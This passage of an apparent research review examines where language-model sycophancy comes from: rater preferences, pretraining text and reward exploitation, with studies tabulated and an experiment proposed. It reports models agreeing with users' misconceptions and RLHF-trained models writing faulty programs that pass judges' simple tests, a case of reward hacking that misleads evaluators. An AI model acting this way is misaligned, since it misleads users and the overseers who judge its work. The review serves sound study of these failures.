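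Geva and colleagues then tested the model on workers whose examples it had never seen. On OpenBookQA, accuracy was 12 to 23 points lower than on a random test set of the same size. On CommonsenseQA and MNLI, it was lower in only about half the cases. To check whether some workers wrote harder questions, they moved between 10% and 30% of a productive worker's examples into the training set. Accuracy on that worker's remaining examples rose by 10 to 20 points on OpenBookQA and CommonsenseQA, which would not have happened if the questions were only harder. On MNLI, accuracy hardly changed.

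These are habits of writing, and the labels that went with them were not necessarily wrong. The study used one size of model, so it gives no evidence about whether a larger model would have relied on these habits more or less. It does show how an ordinary test set can hide this reliance, because the same workers usually write the training and test examples.

### Raters who prefer agreement

Developers commonly train chatbots by reinforcement learning from human feedback. They train a *reward model* to predict which answers human raters will choose, then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The resulting chatbots often agree with users who are wrong, a tendency called *sycophancy*.

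Sycophancy may be an error learned from human raters, if they favour agreeable answers and the reward model picks this up. But a chatbot could also have learned it from its pretraining text. Or the reward model could overrate some answers that no rater judged, and training could push the chatbot towards them. Each explanation calls for a different remedy, and better raters would help mainly with the first.

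Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, tested whether raters prefer answers that agree with the user. They used 15,000 pairs of answers from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of raters' choices. GPT-4 compared the answers in each pair on 23 features, such as which was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs, and a simple statistical model predicted the raters' choices from these features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors, but the effect was modest, since no single feature changed the probability of a choice by more than about 6 percentage points. Raters also favoured truthful answers.

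The statistical model predicted 71.3% of new choices correctly, almost as many as a reward model with 52 billion parameters trained on the same data (about 72%). A couple of dozen numbers apparently capture much of what a large reward model learns about these raters, which lends some support to Yudkowsky's claim that rater behaviour is compact. A small model might still be unable to learn the same pattern, because GPT-4 had to identify the features first.

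Sharma and colleagues also used 266 common misconceptions to test the reward model with which Anthropic trained its chatbot Claude 2. The model scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction 95% of the time. This may partly reflect a preference for explanation, since the bare corrections had none. Corrections with an explanation usually scored higher than the agreeable answers, but on the hardest misconceptions the agreeable answer still won 45% of the time. Crowd workers also chose the truth less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. The test was severe because the researchers had picked each agreeable answer from 4,096 attempts as the one that a reward model scored highest. They did not compare reward models of different sizes.

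Agreement is not always a mistake. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used a language model to judge whether the user's claim was valid and how far each answer agreed with it. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable answer minus how often they preferred the less agreeable one, in percentage points.

| User's claims | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
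|---|---|---|---|
| All | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, factual | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Contested, factual | +9.8 | +7.8 | +1.1 |
| Invalid, moral or interpersonal | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |

On factual claims, raters favoured agreement most when the user was right. A reward model could still learn from this that agreement is good in general, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out. The bottom row is more worrying for Chatbot Arena, where ordinary users vote on answers, but Community Alignment's annotators, who came from five countries, leaned slightly the other way. If these figures are right, human raters do not share a single pattern of error, and what a reward model learns depends on who the raters are and what the developers ask them to do. This part of the study analysed existing data and trained no models, so it did not examine the effect of network size.

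### Sycophancy before preference training

Chatbots can be sycophantic before they have learned anything from raters' choices. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) tested three openly available models whose developers had released a copy after each stage of training: SmolLM3 (3 billion parameters), OLMo 3 (7 billion) and Tülu 3 (8 billion). In one test, taken from *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez, Ringer and colleagues, 2022), users describe their background and views and then ask which of two positions the model supports. Another test measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer about mathematics or medicine when the user objected.

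| Test and model | After pretraining | After example conversations | After preference training | Final version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sides with user's opinion, SmolLM3 | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Sides with user's opinion, OLMo 3 | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Sides with user's opinion, Tülu 3 | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
| Abandons correct answer, SmolLM3 | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
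| Abandons correct answer, OLMo 3 | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| Abandons correct answer, Tülu 3 | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |

A third test, of flattery in personal advice, brought the total to nine comparisons. Preference training raised sycophancy in four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. OLMo 3's largest late increase, from 81.8% to 93.5% on the opinion test, came after preference training, in a stage that rewards verifiably correct answers. Sharma and colleagues also found that Claude 2 was already sycophantic when its reinforcement learning began.

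The scores after pretraining suggest that sycophancy comes from ordinary text, at least on questions of opinion. The scores on factual questions are harder to interpret, because a model that has only been pretrained may change its answers easily for reasons unrelated to sycophancy. The second column of scores does not rule out learned error either. Example conversations show a model what a good answer looks like, so if the people or chatbots that wrote them were too agreeable, the model can learn this from them, as it could from raters' choices. Yang and colleagues looked for internal activity associated with sycophancy and measured how strongly each training dataset produced it. For every model, the four highest-scoring datasets consisted of example conversations. The researchers caution that this does not prove cause and effect.

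The three models differ in size, but also in their data and training, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of size.

Some sycophancy also depends on the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues tested 14 models and found that placing a user profile directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average, with no further training.

### Training that exploits a flawed reward

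Optimisation can produce misleading answers even when no rater has labelled anything. The clearest example is an experiment whose results are now in doubt. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained 7-billion-parameter models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs. People then had 3 minutes to judge each answer and 10 minutes to judge each program.

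| Task and source of reward | Change in human approval | Judges' error rate | Wrong answers that judges accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, reward model for this task | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programs, two simple tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | up 18.3 points |

The share of correct answers barely rose. On the programming task, the reward depended on whether a program passed the two easiest of its tests. The researchers chose this reward because their judges tended to check programs with a few simple tests. The trained model wrote faulty programs that passed the judges' own tests and were harder to read. It cannot have learned this from raters' labels, because the reward on this task did not use them.

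*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, 2025) reports major bugs in the code used by Jiaxin Wen and colleagues, which Chandna, Fluri and Carroll think made the reward unrealistically easy to exploit. When they corrected the problems in one of the experiments, they could no longer find evidence for the original claim, though a longer version of their critique adds that their evidence is not comprehensive. Exploitation of this kind remains plausible, but Wen and colleagues' figures are a poor guide to how common it is in well-built systems. The figures also don't show the effect of model size, because the study used only 7-billion-parameter models.

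Bhattacharjee and colleagues give a milder example, in which a language model was the judge. They told it to reward qualities such as empathy or supportiveness, and used its scores to train a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. After 1,000 steps, the Llama model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than when the judge was told to play down the same qualities. The researchers had looked for qualities likely to have this effect.

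One of Sharma and colleagues' experiments separates the effect of the reward model from that of the model writing the answers. They told an earlier Claude model to agree with users' misconceptions, collected 4,096 answers to each, and used the Claude 2 reward model to pick the best. On the hardest misconceptions, the chosen answer was sycophantic about 75% of the time. With an ideal judge, which always prefers a truthful answer, the figure was about 25%, presumably because some sets of answers contained no truthful one. The reward model accounts for the other 50 percentage points. But the hardest misconceptions were the ones Claude 2 rated most likely to be true, so the reward model may have chosen sycophantic answers because it lacked the knowledge to spot the error, rather than because it had learned from its raters to prefer agreement.

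### Comparisons of model size

Perez and colleagues compared language models of different sizes and found that larger ones were more likely to repeat the user's view, as one would expect if larger models were better at simulating people. But most of the questions had no correct answer, so agreeing with the user was not an error in the sense that a wrong label is. A larger model is also better at working out from a short biography which answer the user would like, and that alone would make it agree more often.

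*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* compares three pretrained models after fine-tuning on data with wrong labels. The table shows their scores with clean data and with 40% of the labels wrong. Each task has its own scale, and higher scores are better.

| Task | GPT-2, 0.12 billion | Qwen2, 0.5 billion | Llama-2, 7 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment of reviews | 91.3 → 75.5 | 94.4 → 57.7 | 94.1 → 85.1 |
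| Answering questions | 35.5 → 31.6 | 68.0 → 49.7 | 85.7 → 73.9 |
| Translation | 5.1 → 1.8 | 44.8 → 42.7 | 52.0 → 50.4 |

The drop in score shows no steady trend with model size. The largest model's score dropped least on sentiment and translation, while the smallest model's dropped least on question answering, where it was already low. The three models also differ in design and pretraining. Some results are erratic too. Llama-2's score on question answering fell to 52.2 with 30% wrong labels, well below its score with 40%.

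The errors in this study were random, so it could not have detected a model learning annotators' habitual errors. It cites Zhu and colleagues (2022), who found that BERT coped well with artificial label errors but much less well with realistic ones that depended on the text. Their finding is a reason to doubt that robustness to random errors extends to human errors.

### An experiment that could separate the causes

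To tell the three causes apart, researchers would need preference data in which they know every error. They could take pairs of answers that experts have checked and add citations to an invented journal, equally often to right and wrong answers. They would then relabel the pairs as if the raters trusted that journal, so that any answer citing it beats one that does not. The new label would be wrong in pairs where only the wrong answer cites the journal.

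The next step would be to train reward models of several sizes from one family on three versions of the data: one with the experts' labels, one with the planted habit, and one with the same number of wrong labels scattered at random. Each model would then score new expert-labelled pairs in which only the wrong answer cites the journal.

A reward model that favours the journal only after training on the planted habit has learned the raters' error. If it also favours the journal after training on the experts' labels, the preference probably comes from pretraining, perhaps from a general tendency to favour citations. The learned error is therefore the difference between how often the model prefers the wrong answer after each kind of training, and this difference matters when comparing models of different sizes. For example, a small reward model might prefer the wrong answer 20% of the time after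 training on expert labels and 60% after training on the planted habit, while a large one might do so 5% and 55% of the time. The large model makes fewer mistakes in both cases, but it has learned more of the raters' error, because its rate rises by 50 percentage points and the small model's by 40.

To detect exploitation, the researchers would train copies of the same chatbot against each reward model and have experts check their answers throughout training. Mistakes that appear only with the planted habit come from the raters. If other mistakes become more common even with a reward model trained on the experts' labels, and that reward model scores them highly, the chatbot is exploiting its reward.

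The learned error should grow with model size if larger models are better at simulating annotators, but shrink if they mainly gain knowledge of the truth. The effect of size may depend on the habit, so the experiment should include habits that annotators follow nearly always, habits they follow less than half the time, and some that are harder to describe than trust in one journal. Burns and colleagues' results with weak supervisors and Jerry Wei and colleagues' results with swapped labels suggest that larger models might copy simple habits more than smaller models do, and complicated habits less.
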